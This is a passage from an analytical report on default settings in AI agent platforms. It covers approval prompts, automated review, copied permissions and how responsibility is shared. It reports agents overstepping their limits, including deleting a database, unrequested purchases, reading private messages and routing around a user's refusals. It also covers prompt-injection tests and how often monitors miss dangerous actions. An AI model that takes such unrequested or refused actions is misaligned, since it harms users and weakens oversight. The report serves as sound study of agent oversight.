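This method still can't show whether the 27 per cent were indifferent or had missed a setting they would have disliked. To find out, a vendor could pick a random half of the builders who have kept a default for several months and show them the setting, its value and what it does. Each option, including "I don't mind", would have an equally prominent button, and none would be preselected. If 30 per cent of that half switched within a month, compared with 2 per cent of the others, about 28 per cent of the builders who kept the default would reject it once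 they knew about it.

The screen itself might make people suspect that something was wrong. The vendor could check this by running the same test on builders who started with the opposite default. If both groups ended up with a similar mix of settings, the mix would probably reflect what builders want. If most builders in both groups switched away from their default, the screen would be the more likely cause.

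### Builders who never opened the settings page

The furniture shop's manager may not have known that the approval menu existed, so the vendor can't infer from her use of the default that she agreed to it, and a critic can't infer that she objected.

She could also have seen a setting but misread it, as people misread the X on a cookie banner. A builder could reasonably think a blank list of SharePoint folders means no folders, but in Microsoft's specification it means every file the user can open.

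Inaction is also hard to treat as acceptance when a vendor changes a default after release. When Claude Code moved to automated review, some of its users had never touched the approval setting. If doing nothing counts as acceptance, they accepted first the prompts and then the review. A defender could say that they had accepted Anthropic's judgement, whatever it was. Some builders probably do rely on the vendor this way, but that defence works only if the default matches what the vendor thinks best, and Microsoft's default for workflow approvals did not.

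Evidence that a builder opened the page and saw the default value would make it more likely that they had accepted it, but the Ofcom trial suggests that this wouldn't be proof. It also wouldn't show that anyone else had accepted the default. Unlike privacy settings, which mostly concern the user's own data, a builder's settings determine what an agent does with other people's files and messages. For example, the colleague whose absences are in the shift supervisor's rota had no setting to change.

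## How often people change the defaults of AI agents

The fullest data on how people use an agent's settings come from Claude Code, where many users switched away from the ask-first default before Anthropic replaced it in August 2026. No vendor appears to publish the share of users who keep any given agent setting. For no-code platforms, no figures are even roughly comparable to those for Claude Code.

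### Leaving the prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. When Anthropic announced the switch to automated review in August, it added figures for June. Both sets of figures date from when users had to approve actions by default.

| Measure | What it counts | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
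| Full auto-approval, newer users | Sessions of people with fewer than 50 sessions | Published February 2026 | About 20% |
| Full auto-approval, most experienced users | Sessions of people with about 750 sessions | Published February 2026 | Over 40% |
| Wrote a rule allowing shell commands | Active command-line users | June 2026 | 49.5% |
| Ever bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | Users | June 2026 | 62% |
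| Prompts off from the start | Interactive sessions | June 2026 | 25% |

The 62 per cent includes anyone who clicked "don't ask again" even once, so it overstates how many people abandoned prompts. At most 38 per cent had left the default completely untouched. Claude Code had existed for only about 16 months by then, whereas half the employees at the three pension firms still had both defaults after three years.

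The rules were also broad. Five per cent of users allowed every shell command, and another 43 per cent allowed any program in a language such as Python. Anthropic considers the two practically equivalent because such a program can do almost anything. Nearly everyone who wrote a rule therefore gave up most of the protection that prompts offered for shell commands. Similarly, some workers in the pension records cut their contributions to zero when their employer raised the default saving rate. The share of users with a shell rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

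Some people who stopped using approval prompts still supervised the agent. In the February data, people with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in. It adds that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would need more correction anyway.

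The February figures compare users with different amounts of experience, and people who disliked the product had probably left before their 750th session. Neither set of figures measures the default effect, because all these users started with the same default. The August switch made it possible to measure that effect, but Anthropic's October update on the rollout does not report how many people kept automated review.

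### Why prompts wear a default away

Anthropic says that developers can face dozens or hundreds of approval decisions a day. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the user sent about four messages, and the agent took around ten actions in response to each. Reading files needs no approval, so a typical session has fewer than 40 approval prompts.

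If people have a 1-in-1,000 chance of changing a setting each time they encounter it, a developer who sees 40 prompts a day from a default setting has about a 45 per cent chance of still having that default after 20 working days, or 800 prompts (0.999⁸⁰⁰). A builder who encounters a retrieval setting twice in the same period has a 99.8 per cent chance of keeping the default, even if both dislike their defaults equally.

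Prompts also make the change easy. According to the security company UpGuard (2026), when a user keeps allowing similar actions, Claude Code offers to add a rule that allows them in future. Because the rule has to cover variations on the action, it can be broad enough to allow any Python script or any web address. The user can accept the rule while still annoyed by the prompt, without having to find a menu or work out what to write.

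For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more about how they handle permission requests from AI agents. One interviewee said that prompts defeat the point of being faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third of the 107 people who answered the permission questions said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a platform shouldn't treat it as a stable preference. A rule that someone accepted to stop the prompts may not reflect a stable preference either.

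*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and 80 involved actions that users had set the agent to approve automatically. These users knew the risk but accepted it to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports cover only incidents, so they can't show how common the setting is or how often it does harm.

Annoyance is only part of the explanation, though. If full auto-approval had reached 20 per cent by the 50th session and kept spreading at the same rate, it would have reached about 96 per cent by the 750th (1 − 0.8¹⁵), but it reached only a little over 40 per cent. Some users probably turned it on from the start, while others used rules to remove the most frequent prompts and kept the rest. Others want to be asked. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22 per cent refused to give blanket permission, though the share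 among all developers may differ because the sample came partly from the researchers' contacts and online communities.

### Interrupting and silent defaults

These findings suggest the hypothesis that people gradually abandon defaults that interrupt them, such as approval prompts, but keep those that work silently, such as a wide retrieval scope.

UpGuard collected 18,470 personal Claude Code permission files from public code repositories. Of these, 22.2 per cent allowed the agent to delete any file without asking, and 14.5 per cent allowed it to run any Python program. Only 1.1 per cent contained a rule forbidding anything. Claude Code offers to write a rule allowing an action when someone keeps approving it, but people have to think on their own to add a rule that forbids one.

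That fits the hypothesis, but many people may have had little need to forbid actions, because the ask-first default already prompts them before any action without a rule. This explanation is less convincing for people who had allowed all of Python, since a few prohibitions could have limited the possible damage. The sample is also unusual, since developers normally keep these files private. And because every file in it contains permissions that someone granted, it can't show how many people never changed anything.

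Some of UpGuard's risk figures are probably also too high. It counted the 29 per cent of files that allowed every use of `find`, a file-search command, as dangerous because `find` can also run other programs. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) first made the same judgement, then found that, according to Claude Code's documentation, a rule allowing `find` does not cover uses that run other programs, so they removed 62 findings.

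People seem to write down what an agent should know much more often than what it may do. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,853 public repositories set up for programming agents. Most had a file of instructions, but fewer than 20 per cent of those set up for Claude Code had a shared settings file. The figure for Google's Gemini was 62 per cent, perhaps because its settings file also holds the connections to outside tools.

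*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 58 per cent of 6,145 agent configuration files had never been revised after their first version. But half of the files were about four months old or less, so many may not have needed a revision yet. Both studies would also miss settings in personal files or an administrator's console.

### How to test the hypothesis

Automated review interrupts users far less than approval prompts. At Gusto, a software company that uses automated review, its classifier has blocked an action in about 10 per cent of sessions since mid-May. If interruptions drive people away from a default, users should switch away from automated review much more slowly than they did from the prompts. That explanation will look weak if, a year after the switch to automated review, a quarter of sessions again start with all checks off.

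Even if most people keep automated review when it is the default, they may do so because it suits them better rather than because they overlook the setting. A vendor could separate the two explanations by varying how visible a setting is without changing its value. For example, a platform could add a line under each answer for a random half of its builders, such as "Searched all files you can open", with a link to the setting. If those builders narrowed the scope no more often than the others over the next six months, low visibility would not be what keeps wide scopes in place, and builders may be content with them.

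The reverse test would keep "always ask" but vary the number of prompts. A platform could group ten similar requests into one prompt for half its users, then compare how many in each group turned prompts off. Anthropic could also check its existing records to see whether people left the old default sooner after days with many prompts, although busy days may differ in other ways.

### What is known about no-code platforms

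The Claude Code figures may not apply to the furniture shop's manager. Unlike most Claude Code users, she doesn't see the prompts. Programmers can also test an agent's work by running it, which makes it easier to learn when to trust the agent. Anthropic warns that trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine or finance, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

The habit of interrupting may not carry over either. A developer who turns off prompts can still watch the agent work and stop it, but when a builder turns off prompts for an agent that runs overnight, nobody is watching to interrupt it.

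There is little evidence on agents that organisations build themselves. In its February study, Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by agents built on its API, and estimated that 80 per cent came from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. Anthropic considers this an upper limit for direct human oversight. The estimate can't distinguish safeguards that developers chose from defaults they left in place.

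A security company's report on risky settings in low-code platforms, covered by CIO Influence, found that large organisations had built an average of more than 2,600 copilots on these platforms and shared 63 per cent of them too widely. The article is undated and the products have probably changed since. The 63 per cent also combines copilots whose builders widened access with any that were shared too widely by default. Nokod's *The Invisible Enterprise AI Jungle* (2026), a survey of 200 security chiefs, found that security teams could see only 44 per cent of the apps, agents and automations that business users had built. Nokod sells a product for finding the rest, but if the figure is even roughly right, many organisations couldn't work out how often their own users keep the defaults.

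Microsoft (2026) gave more detail, but no percentages, in a February list of ten common mistakes that it sees in real Copilot Studio agents. The mistakes include sharing agents too broadly, letting people use them without signing in and giving agents more access than they need. According to Microsoft's guide to the Copilot Studio security scan, agents require a Microsoft sign-in and use the end user's credentials by default, and the platform warns builders who change either setting. Some builders had therefore changed a cautious default, unless their agents were older than those defaults.

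A sign-in requirement doesn't ask the builder anything, but it can still fit the hypothesis, because a colleague who can't open the agent complains to the builder, who then looks for the setting responsible. A default that blocks people can therefore lead builders to change it, just as one that interrupts them can, but nobody complains about a default that gives too much access until something goes wrong. If this is right, settings will tend to drift towards wider access over time, even if each vendor starts with a careful mix.

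A restrictive default can also cause errors that nobody notices. When the HR agent with the narrow scope missed the two extra days of leave, neither the worker nor the builder had any sign of the error. The hypothesis therefore predicts that a narrow retrieval scope will last longer than a sign-in requirement, though both restrict access.

### Settings that nobody chose

An agent can also have a non-default setting that nobody chose for it. On OpenAI's platform, a builder can duplicate an agent and adapt the copy for another task. Suppose the shop's manager turns off approval for an agent that makes calendar entries, then duplicates it to handle refunds. If the copy keeps the setting, refund emails will go out without an approval prompt. The vendor's records will show two decisions to change the default, although the manager made only one, for calendar entries.

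Some settings are chosen by an AI assistant that drafts the agent. A builder on OpenAI's platform can describe the job in a sentence, review a draft plan and click "Build this agent". The builder will probably check that the plan describes the right job, but may accept its tools and access without checking them. Microsoft's Agent Builder also picks sources to match a description. A setting filled in this way is neither the vendor's default nor clearly the builder's choice, and a small change in the description could produce a different one. Claude Code similarly suggests permission rules for the user to accept.

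An administrator can change the setting for many people at once. Garner Health, for example, made automated review the default for all 550 employees.

The best data on copying are about skills, folders of instructions and scripts that a programming agent can load for a particular kind of task. A skill can carry permissions. Kapner and colleagues found that 101 of 2,660 public agent set-ups (3.8 per cent) contained a skill that approved a broad range of actions in advance. In Claude Code, that approval lasts only until the user's next message, and rules that forbid an action or require the agent to ask first still apply.

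*Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) traced about 2.2 million cases in which a public repository acquired a skill. Repositories mostly copied whole collections at once, so many people probably never considered the skills one by one. One skill with web design guidelines reached 972 repositories through 12 generations of copies. When modified copies gained the power to run commands, their owners had usually switched to another version of the skill rather than adding that power themselves.

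Copied settings are also hard to correct. Only 20.9 per cent of skill copies followed a later change to the original, while copied files of ordinary code received security fixes from their source in 47 to 84 per cent of cases. A vendor or colleague who fixes a template may therefore leave most of its stored copies unfixed.

When people edit skills, they mostly change the parts that concern the task. *From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) found that they most often reworked the operating instructions or adapted the background knowledge to their own project. Salerno and colleagues report that, in the same research, constraints on behaviour stayed largely the same. Seddik adds that 53 per cent of the reused skills were never modified.

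Copying is somewhat selective. The skills Seddik flagged, which included those that approve tools in advance or tell the agent to do something risky, reached 28.6 per cent of repositories. If skills had spread at random, the expected figure would have been 41.1 per cent. Developers may have avoided some of the flagged skills, or risky skills may simply be useful to fewer projects. Builders without technical training might be less selective, but nobody has published comparable data on templates and duplicated agents on no-code platforms.

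To measure retention properly, a platform would need to record whether each value came from the vendor's default, a template, another agent, a drafting assistant or a person using the settings page. It could then count one decision for the manager's calendar agent and none for the refund agent she copied from it.

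## Whether approval prompts protect people

Asking for approval first has a reputation as the safe default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the spring 2026 post that introduced automated review, still called prompting before every file change and command "a safe default". By August the company was arguing that automated review protects people better, and it changed the default.

Whether Anthropic was right to change its mind depends mostly on d, the probability that a reviewer stops an unwanted action. Real reviewers catch far fewer mistakes than the reviewer in the earlier refund email example, who catches all of them.

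An approval is meaningful only if the person sees the action, understands its effect and is able to refuse it. Suppose an employee at the furniture shop gets a prompt before the agent emails a customer about a refund. If the prompt leaves out the amount, she hasn't fully seen the action. If it gives the amount but omits that the customer has already had one refund, she can't tell what effect the email will have. And if refusing means writing the email herself while ten other customers wait, she may click "allow" whatever the prompt shows.

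### Seeing the action and understanding it

Michael and Roesner found no way to approve or refuse anything in ChatGPT's agent mode. They warn that asking for approval by default can make users appear to have control when they have little.

More often, people see the action but can't tell what it will do. In 31 of the 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the prompt showed a command rather than its effect on the user's files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine installation, but anyone who approves it allows the script to run whatever code it contains.

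*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a better approval prompt helps. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent puts the full invoice rows in the file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so a prompt that shows only the recipient and file name gives the user no reason to refuse.

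In the experiment, 80 unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each person saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
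| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The fullest prompt more than halved unsafe approvals, but people took twice as long with it as with the short one. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but with only 20 people per prompt, the fullest prompt's advantage over the log could be due to chance.

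These reviewers were probably more suspicious than people are at work. With the most detailed prompt, they refused about 14 per cent of harmless requests, while Claude Code users refuse 3 per cent of all requests. An office worker who sees a bad request once a month would therefore probably catch a smaller share of them than Hossain's volunteers did.

People who are careful elsewhere don't necessarily read approval prompts carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67 per cent of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance.

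Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavy users hear about more incidents and see more prompts. The survey can't show what causes the gap, but it gives vendors little reason to expect that a warning in the documentation would make people read prompts.

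### Being able to refuse

A user who refuses an approval request doesn't always control what the agent does next. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who had refused several requests from Codex. The agent eventually stopped asking and continued the task another way, and the developer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals.

Vendors design agents to look for another route when one is blocked, which is often what the user wants. If an agent can't read one folder, it may find the same information in a public document. But a person who refuses to let an agent open a password file might mean "don't open that file" or "don't do anything that needs my password". Users can't show which they mean with a "deny" button, and Salerno and colleagues recommend that vendors offer both choices.

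Deadlines also make it harder to refuse approval. Another interviewee said they had three hours to deliver some work and did not read anything the agent produced. On a no-code platform, an end user who refuses may have to do the task by hand, because only the builder can fix the agent.

### Anthropic's comparison of people and automated review

Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in March 2026. By August, Anthropic put the rate at 97 per cent. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if one action in a thousand is overreach, a reviewer who never makes a mistake will still approve 99.9 per cent of actions.

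The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they are willing to say no when they have something substantial to judge. The two rates aren't quite comparable, though, because people often reject a plan in order to improve it, and there is seldom anything to improve in a single command.

To measure d directly, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study and worked in an environment built for it. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

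The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Automated review blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the rate for automated review stayed flat.

The testers caught few of the dangerous commands that automated review missed, stopping only six of 116. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

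The sample is large enough that chance can't explain the gap, but there are other reasons for caution:

- Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits when customers let agents run for longer.
- The testers had nothing at stake. Someone who knows that a computer exists only for a study can reasonably approve a command they would refuse on their own.
- Anthropic doesn't report how often each side would have refused harmless commands in this test. Software that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent.
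- Anthropic doesn't say whether it varied the position of the dangerous prompt at random. Testers who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier people from the start.

The testers also had some advantages over ordinary users. They knew that someone was evaluating them, and the planted command was obvious. So 13.6 per cent could be too low or too high for people working on their own files.

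Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model rated how severe any harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of sessions under manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those under automated review.

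Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. For example, people who handle live databases might prefer to approve each action, which would put more of the dangerous work in the manual group. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged automated sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be equally common in both modes across all sessions.

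Manual mode still applies the rules that many users had written to let shell commands run without a prompt, whereas automated review ignores the broadest of those rules. Some of the harm in the manual sessions may therefore have come from commands that nobody was asked to approve. That harm would still count against the old default as people used it, but it would not show that reading prompts fails to protect them.

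### When people write their own rules

Yan tested people more like the shop's manager. In August 2026, 113 US residents who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Everyone had the same assigned tasks. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for those tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

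One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the participant. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approved each action | Automated review, then approval | Wrote their own rules |
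|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for each action (95 per cent confidence interval: 8.1 to 32.1). The difference between the rules and automated review was less certain.

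Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions still came to them as prompts. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under the rules, participants had approved 133, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. Every attempt to read private information that day was overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped them all without blocking anything legitimate, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" there too.

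It is unclear why people who had written rules approved more. They saw prompts only in categories they had set to "ask", so the approval rate for a category leaves out anyone who objected strongly enough to set it to "never". But that can't explain the whole difference, because even counting those automatic refusals, about 60 per cent of overreach went ahead, compared with 40 per cent when people approved each action. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already made the risky decisions. They reported as much control over the agent as the other groups did, so a vendor couldn't have found the problem by asking customers how much control they felt they had.

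Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't require it, but a traveller may be glad that the agent offered to call the airport. Of the people asked to approve every action, 88 per cent allowed that call. With that call excluded, they stopped 68 per cent of overreach. Other approvals plainly contradicted what people had said earlier. The rules group saw prompts for 56 overreach actions of a kind they had said the agent should never take, and approved 24 of them.

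Recruitment was random at first, but Yan later added people only to the rules group. In the original sample, the difference was slightly larger, at 25 points, but the rules group had just 16 people. The day was also simulated, so nobody's money or messages were at risk.

Even so, people who approved each action in Yan's study stopped overreach more than four times as often as Anthropic's testers stopped the planted command. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of what the agent would do, including the amount or recipient. They saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of them for overreach. The furniture shop's prompts would be as easy to read as Yan's, but mistakes would be as rare as in ordinary programming work, so the shop's d could be anywhere between the two studies' rates.

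### Fatigue mistaken for preference

People's own accounts of how carefully they read permission requests are a poor substitute for measuring it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48 per cent of the 107 people who answered the permission questions said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them and 21 per cent said they approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). But 70 per cent said they paid close attention to permissions.

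An approval record doesn't show whether the person read the request. Someone who reads every request and finds it harmless leaves the same record as someone who clicks "allow" just to dismiss the prompt.

Suppose a platform offers to stop asking after ten approvals in a row. If a user approves 97 per cent of requests, each independently of the others, the chance that any ten in a row are all approved is about 74 per cent (0.97¹⁰). The platform would soon make the offer to nearly everyone, whether or not they had read the requests.

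Yan suggests a narrower version, in which the platform proposes a rule for one recipient after the user has repeatedly approved messages to them, and the user confirms it. This limits how much a tired user can authorize. But the confirmation is another prompt, and it comes just after the user has shown a habit of approving them.

### The refund emails with a real reviewer

The earlier rule is to ask when q × d × h is greater than c. For the refund emails, the error rate q was 1 per cent, the harm h was $50 and the cost of a prompt c was $0.20, for 20 seconds of an employee's time. With d at 13.6 per cent instead of 100, the left side falls from $0.50 to

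**0.01 × 0.136 × $50 = $0.068**

Checking 1,000 emails at $0.20 each would cost the shop $200 and prevent $68 of losses, so the shop should now let the agent act without waiting for approval.

Asking for approval becomes worthwhile again when a wrong email costs more than about $147, or $0.20 ÷ (0.01 × 0.136). The threshold is $400 for a reviewer who has already answered 50 prompts and catches 5 per cent of wrong emails. The table gives the average cost per email. Its last column excludes the cost of running automated review and of its false alarms.

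| Cost of a wrong email | Act at once | Ask a perfect reviewer | Ask a reviewer who catches 13.6% | Automated review that catches 89% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $0.50 | $0.20 | $0.63 | $0.06 |
| $147 | $1.47 | $0.20 | $1.47 | $0.16 |
| $1,000 | $10.00 | $0.20 | $8.84 | $1.10 |

At $1,000, the prompt is worth its cost, but the shop still loses $8.64 an email to mistakes that the reviewer lets through. A prompt can therefore be better than nothing and still protect people badly. By this rule, it is sensible for a vendor to turn prompts on for dangerous actions, but the prompts don't make those actions safe.

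The result for the $50 email depends on each prompt taking 20 seconds. A reviewer who misses so much may be clicking almost at once, and if a prompt takes less than 6.8 seconds, asking even this reviewer is worthwhile. In Yan's study, the people who approved every action took about 7.9 seconds per prompt, a little above that threshold. Interruptions also take more time than the prompt itself, because people have to find their place again afterwards.

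Fuller prompts can stop more unsafe requests, but they take longer. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the short description stopped 45 per cent of unsafe requests and took 16.3 seconds, while the fullest prompt stopped 76 per cent and took 33.2 seconds. If those rates held for refund emails, the fuller prompt would be worth the extra time once a mistake cost more than about $55. If its platform allowed it, the shop could therefore use short prompts for small refunds and full ones for large refunds.

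The shop could also ask a person to approve every email that automated review had passed. If the person and the automated review overlapped as much as they did in Anthropic's experiment, the person would catch an extra 0.57 per cent of mistakes, and the prompt would be worth its cost only if a wrong email cost more than about $3,500. Damage to a live database can easily cost that much, and Anthropic has recorded agents attempting unrequested changes to one. Its advice to review high-stakes changes by hand makes sense for someone who reads each command far more closely than the testers did.

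Reviewers might read more closely if they got fewer prompts. Yan's automated-review group offers a small test of this. The model cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10 and still sent participants all seven overreach actions. Participants approved 46 per cent of those seven, although a session of 18 actions may be too short for fatigue to matter.

### How often automated review is wrong

The case for replacing people with software depends on how often the software makes mistakes, and the figure of 89 per cent comes from Anthropic, which sells it. Willison, a programmer who has long warned about agent security, accepts that constant prompts don't keep people safe. But he points out that 11 per cent of dangerous commands would still get through, and he wants Anthropic's results independently confirmed.

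Some evidence comes from outside Anthropic, though Anthropic paid for or arranged part of it. Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI systems for safety, ran artificial attacks against Claude Code's automated review. After Anthropic strengthened the review, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The attacks were harsher than ordinary use, so neither figure is an estimate of its miss rate in everyday use.

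Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models under automated review, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against an OpenAI model under Codex's equivalent. But without review, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time. The review had little left to stop, so the result is mostly evidence about the models.

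Researchers who built their own systems report similar error rates. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues designed detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations and raised false alarms on 5 of 120 harmless actions. When the monitor could block actions without asking anyone, one agent did something unsafe in 6 of 120 test runs, down from 52, and the number of harmless tasks it finished fell from 104 to 100. The monitor did worse when its record of the agent's earlier steps was incomplete. Yan's classifier, which judged tools only by their descriptions, missed 14 per cent of the tools that a rule should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4 per cent of the others.

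These rates come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't show which system is best. They suggest, though, that automated review commonly misses somewhere between one in twenty and one in six of the actions it should stop. That is a much smaller share than Anthropic's testers missed, but it is too large for actions that nobody can undo.

Human reviewers also have different habits, so some will notice mistakes that others miss. But when customers keep the same automated review, a type of mistake that gets past it at one company will probably get past it at the others.

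How well such a system works depends heavily on how its rules are written. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested 24 models on 2,643 artificial agent actions. When he added examples of what each rule did and didn't cover, all 23 models for which he could make the comparison caught more violations. In the best-documented case, the share of violations caught rose from 89.3 to 98.2 per cent, and the share of harmless actions interrupted fell from 30.6 to 4.8 per cent. Beno works for Agent Approve, which appears to sell products of this kind, but he has released the data and the rules for others to check.

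An organisation that keeps automated review as its default therefore also keeps the vendor's wording of those rules. The shop's manager has probably never read them, even though they determine which of her agent's mistakes reach a customer.

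## Who is responsible for what a default does

Suppose the furniture shop's agent, built in Copilot Studio with the default setting for workflow approvals, uses an old order number and refunds $400 to the wrong customer. The manager never saw the setting that would have made the agent ask first, and nobody at Microsoft knew that the shop issued refunds this way. Microsoft and the manager can each argue that the other was better placed to prevent the mistake. Which of them is responsible depends partly on what "responsible" means.

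### Four senses of responsibility

Someone causes an outcome if something they did made it more likely. They are to blame if they also knew or should have known of the risk, could have acted differently and had no good excuse. They have to explain if other people are entitled to ask why they acted as they did and what they will change. They have to make amends if they owe something towards the loss, such as money or the work of putting things right.

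The shop owes the right customer an explanation and $400 even if nobody there did anything wrong. Sharing blame also works differently from sharing payment. If Microsoft pays $100 of the loss, the shop has $100 less to pay, but the manager is no less careless if Microsoft was also at fault.

Harm can be hard to trace to a single default. On the imaginary platform, the agents that act at once by default commit 8,000 cases of overreach a day. If a quarter of those agents would have asked first under the opposite default, they account for 2,000 of the cases. Reviewers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would have stopped 13.6 per cent of those, so the default causes about 272 cases a day. Nobody can tell which cases those are, so no customer could show that the default caused their own loss, though the vendor could work out that it causes about 100,000 cases a year.

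### The vendor's argument

Vendors usually argue along these lines:

1. The vendor documented the setting.
2. The builder could change it.
3. The builder knew what the agent was for, and the vendor didn't.
4. Whoever knows the use and can change the setting answers for the result.

One view is that the builder is responsible for what the agent does. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, takes this position in its documentation for Kiro, a programming agent: "You are responsible for all actions performed by Kiro."

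The third premise is usually true and important. The shop's manager knew her agent would send refunds, and if builders never had to answer for what their agents did, they would have little reason to check their settings. The first two premises are weaker than they look. Publishing a page doesn't mean builders know what is on it, as the research on privacy settings showed, and "could change it" covers both a visible switch and one that needs an administrator's permission.

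The fourth premise supports only part of the conclusion, because it gives a reason for the builder to answer for the default but no reason to exempt the vendor. It also leaves open whether "answers" means explaining, taking the blame or paying.

Users and AWS share responsibility for what Kiro's trusted commands allow. Users can list commands that Kiro may run without approval, and Kiro checks only how a command begins. Someone who trusts every command starting with `npm`, a tool for installing code packages, therefore also trusts one that starts that way and goes on to delete files. AWS explains this on its *Privacy and security* page, updated in August 2026, and says that it puts "full responsibility on you" to write the patterns carefully. But AWS decided how the matching works, and it evidently knows how to separate chained commands, because Kiro's command-line version generates a separate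 rule for each one. Users are responsible for choosing a broad rule, but AWS is responsible for the rule allowing more than it appears to.

### The argument against the vendor

Critics can reply with four premises of their own:

1. The vendor knew that most people would keep the setting.
2. It could change the setting for everyone at once.
3. It saw failures across many customers.
4. It gained from the choice.

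Some writers conclude that the vendor is responsible for what a default does. How well that conclusion holds depends on the setting. Many Claude Code users stopped using approval prompts, so Anthropic could not have assumed that nearly everyone would keep that default. Changing a setting for everyone can also do damage, as when blocking builders' credentials stops background agents from working. A vendor sees a pattern of failures only if it looks for one, which may mean reading records that its customers want to keep private.

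A vendor can usually learn far more than any one customer. A shop sees a single wrong refund, which could have many causes, while the vendor may receive hundreds of similar complaints, so the vendor has a strong duty to investigate and explain. The vendor's profit from the setting is weaker evidence of fault, since companies also profit from good decisions. None of this excuses a builder who was careless.

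### Three tests

If the shop's manager had read Microsoft's advice to require approval for changes made on a user's behalf but left the setting at "No" because she was in a hurry, she would be to blame for the refund. Microsoft would still have to explain why its default contradicted its advice, especially since a vendor with many customers can expect some to be in a hurry.

The vendor has a better case for holding the user responsible when the default was cautious and the user removed the protection. In early 2026, when Claude Code asked for approval by default, the engineer Alexey Grigorev let it carry out changes to a website from start to finish, and it deleted a database holding years of course data. He recovered the data with help from AWS. Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that Grigorev wrote that he had relied too much on the agent and had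 removed safety checks that should have prevented the deletion.

A careful builder might leave the list of SharePoint folders blank to keep the agent out of them, but a blank list lets the agent search them all. Microsoft documented this behavior, and the builder could change the setting and knew the agent's purpose, so the vendor's first three premises hold. Yet it seems wrong to blame the builder for a reasonable misreading. The vendor's argument also needs the premise that the builder had a fair chance to understand the setting.

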